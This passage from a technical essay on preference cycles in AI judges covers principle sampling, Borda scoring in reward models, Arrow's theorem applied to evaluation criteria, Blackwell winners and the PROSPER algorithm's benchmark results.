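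The direction of the cycles does not show whether the intransitivity is genuine either. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which describes a method for filtering cycles out of AI feedback, suggests looking for rock-paper-scissors patterns that recur across samples as a sign of genuine intransitivity. In this example, nine out of ten cycles run in the same direction, although the majority preference has no cycle. A developer therefore has to estimate the three probabilities separately.

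The ceiling does not apply when the judge writes principles for each pair, because the principles depend on which responses it is comparing. In the earlier example, where A cites a source, B gives an example and C states a limitation, a judge that always chose the same criterion for a given pair would produce a cycle every time.

### One draw for a group, or many draws for a pair

If a single principle decides every comparison in a group, the verdicts match that principle's ranking and contain no cycle. A different principle may decide the next group. With Condorcet's three rankings, one group might produce the ranking A, B, C and the next B, C, A. The principles still conflict, but the conflict now appears as disagreement between groups.

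A shared draw has this effect only if what the judge draws is transitive. A single principle such as "choose the shorter response" is transitive, but a list of several criteria may not be. A shared draw also does not remove the judge's random errors or its sensitivity to order.

Another option is to draw several principles for each comparison and take the majority verdict. The next table gives the resulting cycle rates for the three sets of principles above.

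| Draws per comparison | Condorcet's three rankings | Two opposite rankings, equal weight | Two opposite rankings, 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | 42% | 25% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 11 | 68% | 25% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 88% | 25% | Below 0.001% |

More draws make each verdict more likely to match the underlying majority. That removes the accidental cycles in the last column but makes the real cycle in the first column nearly certain to appear. Two opposite principles of equal weight have no majority, so every verdict remains a coin toss. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* varies the prompt instead of the principle, and more variation of that kind could also make a real cycle easier to see.

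DeepSeek-GRM also uses many draws. In each draw, the model writes a new set of principles and scores every response in the group. A response's final reward is the sum of its scores, so the rewards cannot form a cycle, however many draws there are. Liu and colleagues call this voting, but unlike a majority vote, the sum reflects how much higher one response scored than another.

The earlier responses have scores for correctness, concision and style of A = (10, 3, 6), B = (6, 9, 3) and C = (3, 6, 9). If each draw selects one of the three criteria with equal probability, taking the majority over many draws produces the cycle, while summing the scores puts A narrowly ahead. With only a few draws, the summed scores can rank the responses differently from run to run, but each run's ranking is consistent.

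This guarantee holds only within one group of responses. DeepSeek-GRM takes the other responses as input before it generates its principles, so a response's score may depend on the responses submitted with it. If a developer submitted A with B, B with C and C with A in three separate calls, the results could form a cycle.

### What a reward model learns from mixed labels

When a reward model is fitted to a judge's labels, its input usually doesn't include the principle that produced each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for such information, which is missing from the input but affects the labels. Their examples include datasets that combine labels for several objectives, and differences between annotators.

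They prove that the earlier Borda result holds for such data, so a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda score, or average win probability. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which starts from the fact that the model's predicted win rate for each response equals the observed one at the best fit. Otherwise, changing that response's score would improve the fit. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, responses that win more often must have higher scores.

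Every response has a Borda score of 1/2 both with Condorcet's three rankings and with two opposite principles of equal weight. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish a cycle, in which each response beats another two thirds of the time, from ties. When the two opposite principles are weighted 90 to 10, the Borda scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model learns the ranking A, B, C.

These scores are the same whether the developer draws a principle for each comparison or one for the whole group. The proof uses only the probability that each response beats each other response, which is the same in both cases. With enough data, the reward model therefore learns the same ranking from labels with many cycles as from labels with none.

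The learned ranking can go against the majority even when there is no cycle. Suppose that 60% of draws favour the order A, B, C and 40% favour B, C, A. A beats each rival with probability 0.6, so it is the Condorcet winner. B usually loses to A but always beats C, which gives B a Borda score of 0.7 against 0.6 for A. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although the principle used in most comparisons ranks A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda scoring. Removing C from the data would put A first again, so the result depends on which other responses the developer sampled.

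Labels that record only the winner also omit how much better it is under each principle. If response A is dangerous by one principle and slightly too long by another, the danger counts no more against it than the length. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. DeepSeek-GRM avoids this loss because it sums scores.

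Bai and colleagues kept some of the information by training on the judge's probabilities instead of its choices, and they found that this worked much better. But when the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. If every label becomes 0.4 or 0.6, a win probability of p becomes 0.4 + 0.2p. The gaps between Borda scores shrink to a fifth of their size, but the order of the responses stays the same.

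Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing criteria on a dataset in which half the labels compare responses on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They checked how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Matches human choices on helpfulness |
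|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was nearly as good at judging helpfulness as the model trained for that task, but it preferred the harmful response on a quarter of the prompts. This is evidence about mixed objectives in general, but the experiment did not draw objectives at random for the same pairs, because each objective had its own set of comparisons.

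To detect hidden context, the researchers also trained models that give each response a range of possible scores. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the preference for harmful responses to 13.4% in one version, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. These models can still miss cycles. If the scores follow normal distributions, as in one version, the response with the higher mean is always more likely to win, so the preferences are transitive. Another version allows distributions of any shape and can produce cycles, as Efron's dice do. But independent scores cannot produce a three-response cycle in which every winning probability is above about 0.62, so this version cannot reproduce Condorcet's example, where each probability is 2/3.

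Principle sampling allows a simpler remedy. The developer knows which principle governed each label, so they can record it and fit a separate reward model for each principle. They still have to choose how to combine the scores, but that choice is explicit.

### Indirect evidence and the missing experiment

No one seems to have measured how often labels form cycles under principle sampling. The closest evidence comes from work on whether a mixture of consistent rankings can describe a language model's choices. Chawla and colleagues' hidden-rankings model, which has the same form as principle sampling, often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. But the researchers inferred the rankings from the choices rather than assigning them.

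*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The researchers asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, showing every pair in both orders. Each violation represented one of seven values, such as fairness or loyalty, at one of six levels of severity. Only 13 of the 60 resulting sets of choice probabilities fitted any mixture of transitive rankings. The majority preferences were transitive in 36 of the 60.

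Choices can pass either of the two tests, for fitting a mixture of rankings and for having no majority cycle, while failing the other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each, a mixture of rankings can explain the choices, but the majority preferences cycle. If A always beats B and B always beats C, while A beats C only half the time, the majority preferences don't cycle, but no mixture fits. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that for up to five options, checking every triple is enough to tell whether a mixture fits.

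When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models passed both tests. Averaging can therefore make choices look like a mixture of rankings even when the separate sets of choices do not. This may partly explain why the two studies differ, since Chawla and colleagues fitted their model to choices from several prompt wordings and both orders. These results also mean that the ceiling of one third may not hold for a real judge, whose verdicts under a single principle may already be inconsistent.

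An experiment on principle sampling would need each principle's verdict on each pair. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) collected such verdicts for other purposes in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They also found that a language model given all the principles at once agreed with a majority vote over the same principles only 73% of the time, so an experiment would have to test the two methods separately.

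Their results suggest that noise would be substantial. When the same model applied the same principle again, its votes agreed about 81% of the time. If each vote has a fixed chance e of departing from a settled ranking, two votes on the same pair disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), and a triple forms a cycle with half that probability, e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 19% would correspond to cycles in nearly 10% of triples, even with a single principle.

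The experiment could proceed as follows.

1. Take 1,000 prompts with three responses each and a list of 16 principles. Have the judge compare every pair under every principle in both orders, which takes 96 verdicts per prompt.
2. Simulate a separate draw for each comparison by picking verdicts from this collection, and count the cycles.
3. Simulate one shared draw per prompt. Any cycles that remain come from inconsistency within a principle, so the difference from step 2 measures the effect of sampling.
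4. Take the majority over all 16 principles for each pair, to find how many triples have a real majority cycle.
5. Give the judge the whole list at once, and separately have it write a new principle for each pair. These two conditions need new verdicts.

With 1,000 triples, a cycle rate of one in six would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. If the 16 principles behaved like random rankings without noise, the cycle rate would be 23.4% in step 2 and zero in step 3. The more the principles agree, the closer the step 2 rate would be to the step 3 rate.

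## What is given up by removing the cycles

Every rule that removes cycles gives something up. This follows from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, which shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy every condition on a short list, even though each condition looks modest. Arrow was writing about voters, and some of his conditions are less compelling when the rankings come from criteria.

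### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

Suppose there are at least three responses and at least two criteria. The premises are then:

- **Rankings only.** The method uses only the order in which each criterion puts the responses.
- **Any combination.** It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Pairs on their own.** The verdict on A and B depends only on how each criterion ranks A against B.
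- **Unanimity.** If every criterion ranks A above B, so does the method.
- **No dictator.** No criterion gets its way on every pair where it has a preference.
- **A ranking.** The result is a consistent order, possibly with ties.

No method satisfies all six. Counting criteria satisfies every premise except the last.

The proof is short for three criteria if we also assume that there are no ties and that the method treats all responses alike, so that a verdict depends only on which criteria favor each response.

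1. Let correctness rank the responses A, B, C, concision B, C, A, and style C, A, B. Each comparison sets two criteria against one. If the two always won, there would be a cycle, so a lone criterion must win at least once. Suppose it is correctness, which alone ranks A above C. Correctness then beats the other two whenever they both oppose it.
2. Now let correctness rank the responses A, B, C, concision B, A, C, and style B, C, A. A beats B, because correctness wins alone. B beats C, because all three criteria agree. For the result to be a ranking, A must therefore beat C.
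3. Only correctness and concision rank A above C, so the two together beat style. Swapping the roles of concision and style shows that correctness and style together beat concision. Correctness thus wins with or without allies, which makes it a dictator.

If another criterion wins in step 1, that criterion is the dictator. Arrow's theorem reaches the same conclusion without the two extra assumptions.

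### Whether every combination can occur

Philosophers of science have debated whether Arrow's theorem applies to criteria. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha showed that choosing between rival scientific theories on several criteria has the same formal structure as an election. Morreau replied with a simple model in which two criteria, fit to data and simplicity, rank the theories. The theorem does not apply to this model because the criteria cannot rank the theories in enough different ways. Okasha later argued again that Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theory choice.

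Morreau's point also applies to responses. Voters with different tastes could have ranked the same three candidates in any order, but a given set of responses has fixed lengths, so there is only one way to rank them by concision. A 3-word answer always ranks above a 17-word one on that criterion.

However, a developer chooses the rule before the responses exist. Over thousands of prompts, A, B and C are labels for whatever the model writes, and the criteria may rank them in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes that this reading of the alternatives is not standard, but it suits a judge better than an electorate. The conflict also does not require every combination of rankings, since the proof above used only three.

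*Beyond Arrow* rejects the premise that any combination of rankings can occur in benchmarks, because metrics behave systematically. That is a sound reason when the criteria nearly agree or their rankings are single-peaked. It is weaker when the criteria measure different things, such as accuracy, running time and output length. A developer would then have to check that the combinations that produce cycles are rare.

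### Letting one criterion decide

A dictator among people deprives everyone else of a say, but nobody is wronged if concision never outweighs correctness. Strict priority for correctness may therefore be acceptable, although the other criteria then matter only when correctness ties. If the judge marks mathematical answers right or wrong, many will tie, and the other criteria will decide between them. Ties will be rare if it scores correctness from 0 to 100, so the other criteria will hardly matter.

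A dictator in Arrow's sense need not control anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three in which one member always adopts the opinion of whoever sits closest. He counts as a dictator because he is always on the winning side. Similarly, if two of three accuracy metrics always give the same ranking, majority rule always produces that ranking, so each of the two counts as a dictator.

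Dividing authority between criteria is riskier than giving one criterion all of it. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that if two people each have the final say over some pair of options, the result can be a cycle under a rule that respects unanimity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents this as a conflict between individual rights and unanimity, but the same problem can arise in a rubric, for example if safety decides whenever either response contains code and helpfulness decides otherwise.

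| Response | Helpfulness rank | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|
| X, an answer with code | 1 | 2 |
| Y, an answer in words | 2 | 3 |
| Z, a refusal | 3 | 1 |

X beats Y, since it is better on both criteria. Y beats Z on helpfulness, because neither contains code. Z beats X on safety, which completes a cycle.

Unanimity across criteria is reasonable only if the list of criteria is complete. A response could be more correct, shorter and better written than its rival and still reveal someone's home address. If the rubric doesn't include privacy, that response wins under unanimity. The remedy is to add the missing criterion.

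### Comparing scores across criteria

Arrow assumed that comparing the strength of different people's preferences had no meaning. A judge can score each response on each criterion, which provides more information than a ranking. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sen's proof that Arrow's impossibility remains, even with scores, if each person's scale is unrelated to everyone else's. Scoring on several criteria therefore avoids the impossibility only if the criteria can be compared with each other in some way, and different rules need different comparisons.

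The next table applies three such rules to the earlier scores for correctness, concision and style: A = (10, 3, 6), B = (6, 9, 3) and C = (3, 6, 9).

| Rule | What must be comparable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | The value of a point on each criterion | A has 19, B and C have 18 |
| Highest minimum score | Whether one criterion is satisfied less well than another | All tie at 3 |
| Fewest scores below 5, then correctness | A pass mark for each criterion | One failure each, so A wins on correctness |

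All three rules are transitive. The last corresponds to a pass-or-fail checklist. It requires the least, but it treats a response that barely passes an item the same as one that excels at it.

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between criteria. If the judge scored concision out of 20 instead of 10, doubling every concision score, the totals would be 22 for A, 27 for B and 24 for C, and B would win. The responses would be the same, but a point of correctness would offset half as much concision. Whether people's welfare can be compared in this way is disputed. A developer can set the rate between criteria to suit the purpose, but has to decide, for example, how many extra words are worth reading to avoid a given error.

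Scoring every criterion from 0 to 10 may not settle the rate of exchange between them, because the judge may mark style more harshly than correctness. A 7 would then mean different things on the two criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for voters who grade candidates.

A weighted sum also lets a large enough lead on concision make up for an error. A developer can limit this by capping each response's concision score, for instance by giving full marks to every answer under 50 words. Each response still has one total, so no cycle can result. Capping the gap between two responses, as in the earlier examples, can produce cycles.

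### Averaging ranks

Some methods avoid both cycles and exchange rates by averaging each response's ranks over the criteria, which gives the same order as the Borda score. Averaging ranks violates the premise that each pair is judged on its own, because a response's rank depends on which other responses are present.

*Beyond Arrow* gives an example from High School World History, one of the MMLU subjects in HELM's results. The study ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, running time and output length, then added Llama-2.

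| Place | Before | After adding Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Claude-3-Opus | Qwen1.5 |
| 4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-3-Opus |

Llama-2 was less accurate than the other 15 models, so it changed none of their accuracy ranks. But it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so on running time Claude-3-Opus dropped one place and GPT-3.5 kept its place. The drop added a third of a place to Claude-3-Opus's average rank.

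The study found flips of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. A subject counts if any of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order, so the chance that a particular pair flips is much lower. Still, the result shows that adding a model can often change the order of the others on a leaderboard built on average ranks.

One argument for judging pairs separately is weaker for criteria than for people. Under the Borda count, voters can help their favourite by insincerely ranking its main rival last, but this problem does not arise with criteria. However, the responses in a training group change from step to step, so averaging ranks could reward A over B in one group and B over A in another, even though neither response had changed.

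Rescaling scores within a group causes the same problem. Suppose A scores 8 for correctness and 5 for concision, B scores 6 and 8, and C scores 5 and 0. If the developer rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 within the group and adds the results, A beats B by 1.63 to 1.33. Adding a response with scores of 0 and 4 widens the range for correctness, and B then beats A by 1.75 to 1.63. A weighted sum with fixed scales avoids this problem.

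### Accepting the cycle

A developer could instead do without a ranking. If most criteria favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each verdict correctly states which of the two answers most criteria favour, and any ranking would reverse at least one verdict. Someone choosing between the three answers about the Moon may learn more from being told that A is the most accurate, B the shortest and C the best written than from a single ranking.

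*Beyond Arrow* recommends roughly this procedure. If the majority relation is transitive, evaluators report the ranking. If it isn't, they look for a model that beats all the others (a Condorcet winner). If there is none, they report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, along with the conflicting comparisons inside the group. This group was smaller than the full set of models in 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets without a Condorcet winner.

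Cycles are a problem because a judge often has to choose one option. Arrow later argued for requiring a ranking because choices should not depend on the path taken to them. With a cycle they can, as in a knockout tournament where the draw determines the winner. A shortlist avoids this but still leaves a choice to make. *Beyond Arrow* suggests using the application's priorities, such as taking the most accurate model on the list. With Condorcet's three rankings, the shortlist contains all three responses, and A is chosen if correctness is the priority. If B is removed, C beats A by two criteria to one and wins outright. The choice between A and C therefore depends on whether B is included, which is the same defect as in averaging ranks.

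Whether the cycle is a correct report also depends on whether the sizes of leads on different criteria can be compared. In the scores above, C beats A by 3 points each on concision and style but loses by 7 on correctness. If a point is worth the same on every criterion, A is better overall, and the cycle comes from ignoring the size of the leads. The case for accepting the cycle is strongest when there is no defensible way to weigh points on one criterion against points on another.

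One compromise keeps strict preferences transitive but not ties, so A can tie with B and B with C even though A beats C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, this leaves only rules that give each member of some group of voters a veto. Pan and colleagues' strict rule gives every criterion a veto, and it left 22% of comparisons undecided.

### A randomised winner

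A policy is a rule for producing responses, and it may be random, as a language model usually is. Even when no single response beats all the others, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy beats every rival with a probability of at least one half. In the earlier example with three groups of annotators, A beats B with probability 0.65, B beats C with probability 0.75, and C beats A with probability 0.60. A policy that answers with A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30% wins exactly half its comparisons against each of the three. Economists call such a policy a maximal lottery.

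Pásztor and colleagues point out that this randomness can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. They propose a game in which a leader picks a response and a follower, having seen it, picks another. The leader does not need to randomise, so its choice is predictable, but in this example every option loses to another more often than not. The leader would choose A, which loses to C 60% of the time, because B and C lose to their strongest rivals 65% and 75% of the time. The follower would then pick C.

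### The Blackwell winner

The randomised winner depends only on the combined probabilities, so it can miss a compromise that the separate criteria would reveal. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, which makes it the randomised winner. But most people prefer a half-and-half mixture to either policy, because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed. The theory assumes that such a mixture cannot beat both.

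They therefore keep a separate win probability for each criterion and have the developer specify a target set of acceptable combinations. One target in the example requires at least 40% on both comfort and speed. Another requires at least 30% on each and a total of at least 90%. The Blackwell winner is the policy π that solves

min over π of max over π′ of dist(P(π, π′), S),

where P(π, π′) lists π's win probabilities against a rival π′ on each criterion, S is the target set, and dist is the distance between them. In other words, it comes as close as possible to the target against the rival that pushes it furthest away. The name refers to David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956.

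Condorcet's three rankings show how demanding this can be. Suppose the target is a win probability of at least one half on every criterion. A policy that always answers with A always loses to B on concision. A policy that picks each response a third of the time does better, but against a rival that always answers with A, it ties on correctness a third of the time and otherwise loses. If a tie counts as half a win, its win probability on correctness is 1/6. The same is true on concision against B and on style against C, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/6 on every criterion.

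The order of moves now matters. If the rival chooses first, the policy can copy it and tie, winning with probability 1/2 on every criterion. If the policy chooses first, it can guarantee only 1/6. With a single criterion, the guarantee is 1/2 in either order. Training methods that find a randomised winner by having a model play against itself rely on this equality, so they do not extend directly to several criteria.

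Bhatia and colleagues proved that for any fixed weights on the win probabilities, some target set reproduces the result, but that some Blackwell winners cannot be obtained from any weights. The developer still has to choose the target set, and that choice expresses a trade-off between criteria. Their user study shows how much this choice matters. In the first phase, described earlier, policy C won. The researchers had fixed two target sets in advance, and they tested the two resulting Blackwell winners against C with 41 new participants.

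| Blackwell winner | Share of policies C and E, the top two | Share of the other three | Preferred to C by |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 61% | 39% | 29% |
| R2 | 96% | 4% | 66% |

R2's win over C had a p-value of 0.03. But the hypothesis would have counted as confirmed if either mixture had won, and correcting for two attempts raises the p-value to about 0.06. The study is therefore modest evidence that a Blackwell winner can beat the best single policy. There is clear evidence that a Blackwell winner for a different target can lose to that policy.

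The result may not carry over to chatbots. The simulated car picked a new policy every 18 time steps, so an 80-step drive could blend several styles. But someone who asks a chatbot one question gets one response. If the model answers at random with either a complete response or a concise one, no user receives a response that is moderately good on both criteria.

### The Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner

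Searching for the worst possible rival would be impractical for a large language model. It could also make every policy look bad, as in the example where none could guarantee more than 1/6. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the rival close to a reference model, usually the model before training. They define the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner as the policy that maximises

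min over k and π′ of [Pₖ(π ≻ π′) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)],

averaged over prompts. Here Pₖ is the win probability on criterion k, KL measures how far the rival's distribution of responses departs from the reference model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The judge may be inconsistent even within one criterion, since the definition doesn't require any criterion to be transitive.

Their algorithm, PROSPER, trains a single model in three steps.

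1. **Find the rival.** The penalty makes it possible to write the rival down exactly, without training a second model. It gives each response y′ a probability proportional to π_ref(y′) · exp(−Pₖ(π ≻ y′)/β). This is the reference model with extra weight on the responses that the current policy has most trouble beating.
2. **Find the worst criterion for each prompt.** With that rival, the policy's value on criterion k is −β · log E[exp(−Pₖ(π ≻ y′)/β)], where E averages over responses from the reference model. PROSPER computes this value for every checklist item and keeps the item with the lowest. No mixture of items could give a lower value, so the algorithm does not need to search over weights.
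3. **Update by regression.** Each sampled response receives a score, which is its win probability on the worst item against the reworked rival. For pairs of responses, the algorithm then fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference between their scores. Responses that do well on the worst item become more likely.

As the penalty β shrinks, the value in step 2 moves from the policy's average win probability toward its lowest. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, and the policy beats one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. With a very large β, the value is the average, 0.60. It falls to 0.58 when β is 1 and 0.47 when β is 0.1, and approaches 0.40 as β goes to zero.

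Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the regression is accurate enough, at least one model produced during training comes close to the best possible value. In practice, they estimated the rival and the worst item from two responses by the current model and two by the reference model. With so few samples, an item may look worst partly by chance.

### What the training results show

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WildChecklists, with Qwen3-14B as the judge. They compared PROSPER with two simpler versions. The first used a single verdict from the judge on the whole checklist. The second kept the separate items but used the reference model as the rival. They also ran their own version of RLCF, the checklist method described earlier. GPT-5 mini then judged the trained models on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, and on AlpacaEval.

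| Model | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 25.32 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| RLCF | 41.4 | 17.24 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| Joint verdict | 55.3 | 38.21 | 44.2 | 42.0 |
| Separate items, fixed rival | 51.2 | 33.64 | 47.6 | 45.5 |
| PROSPER | 55.4 | 37.61 | 49.2 | 46.1 |

At this size, keeping the criteria separate did better than the joint verdict on only one of the two benchmarks. PROSPER raised the Arena-Hard score by 6.8 points, compared with 1.8 for the joint verdict. On AlpacaEval the two were level, and the joint verdict was slightly ahead after the correction for length.

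The results for the 3-billion-parameter model favour separate criteria more clearly. PROSPER scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval against 24.7 for the joint verdict, and 26.0 against 22.9 on Arena-Hard. It is unclear why the AlpacaEval gap was 11 points for the smaller model and almost zero for the larger one. A smaller model might benefit more from specific feedback, or the joint-verdict run might have gone badly.

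Even a consistent advantage for PROSPER would not show that judging items separately caused it, because PROSPER also differs from the joint-verdict version in concentrating training on the worst item. A version that judged items separately and averaged the results with fixed weights, with everything else unchanged, would distinguish the two effects. RLCF cannot provide this comparison because its judge scores each response alone. The RLCF comparison is also uncertain on length-controlled AlpacaEval, where the version released by its developers scored 28.08 instead of 17.24.

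The results also do not show that cycles held the other methods back. Judging items separately reduces noise, which could improve training even if no preferences were cyclic. Comparing the gains on prompts with and without cycles would test this more directly.

Protecting the worst criterion can mean giving up large gains on the others. Suppose that, against the same rivals, one policy wins 90% of comparisons on correctness, 90% on helpfulness and 45% on concision, while another wins 46% on all three. The worst-criterion rule ranks the second policy higher, although it is only one percentage point better on concision and 44 points worse on each of the other criteria. PROSPER also doesn't weight criteria by importance, so a minor checklist item can determine how the model is trained on a prompt just because the model does worst on it.

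This approach also has to compare criteria, as Arrow's theorem would suggest. Treating 45% on concision as worse than 46% on correctness assumes that win rates on different criteria can be compared. A win rate does not measure how much better a response is, so losing by two words counts as much as losing by two hundred if the judge is equally sure of both. The win rate also depends on which responses the reference model tends to write, so changing that model can change which policy is best.

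Other benchmarks do not show how large this loss is in practice. PROSPER lowered the larger model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 71.16 to 69.50, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 68.42 to 65.97. But TruthfulQA scores fell by about as much under every training method, and the version with a fixed rival, which also trained on the worst item, raised the IFEval score to 73.75. Zhang and colleagues also had the judge used in training compare the models item by item, and PROSPER's responses beat the original model's about three quarters of the time. That figure is an average over checklist items, so it does not show whether the worst item improved or how much the others declined.
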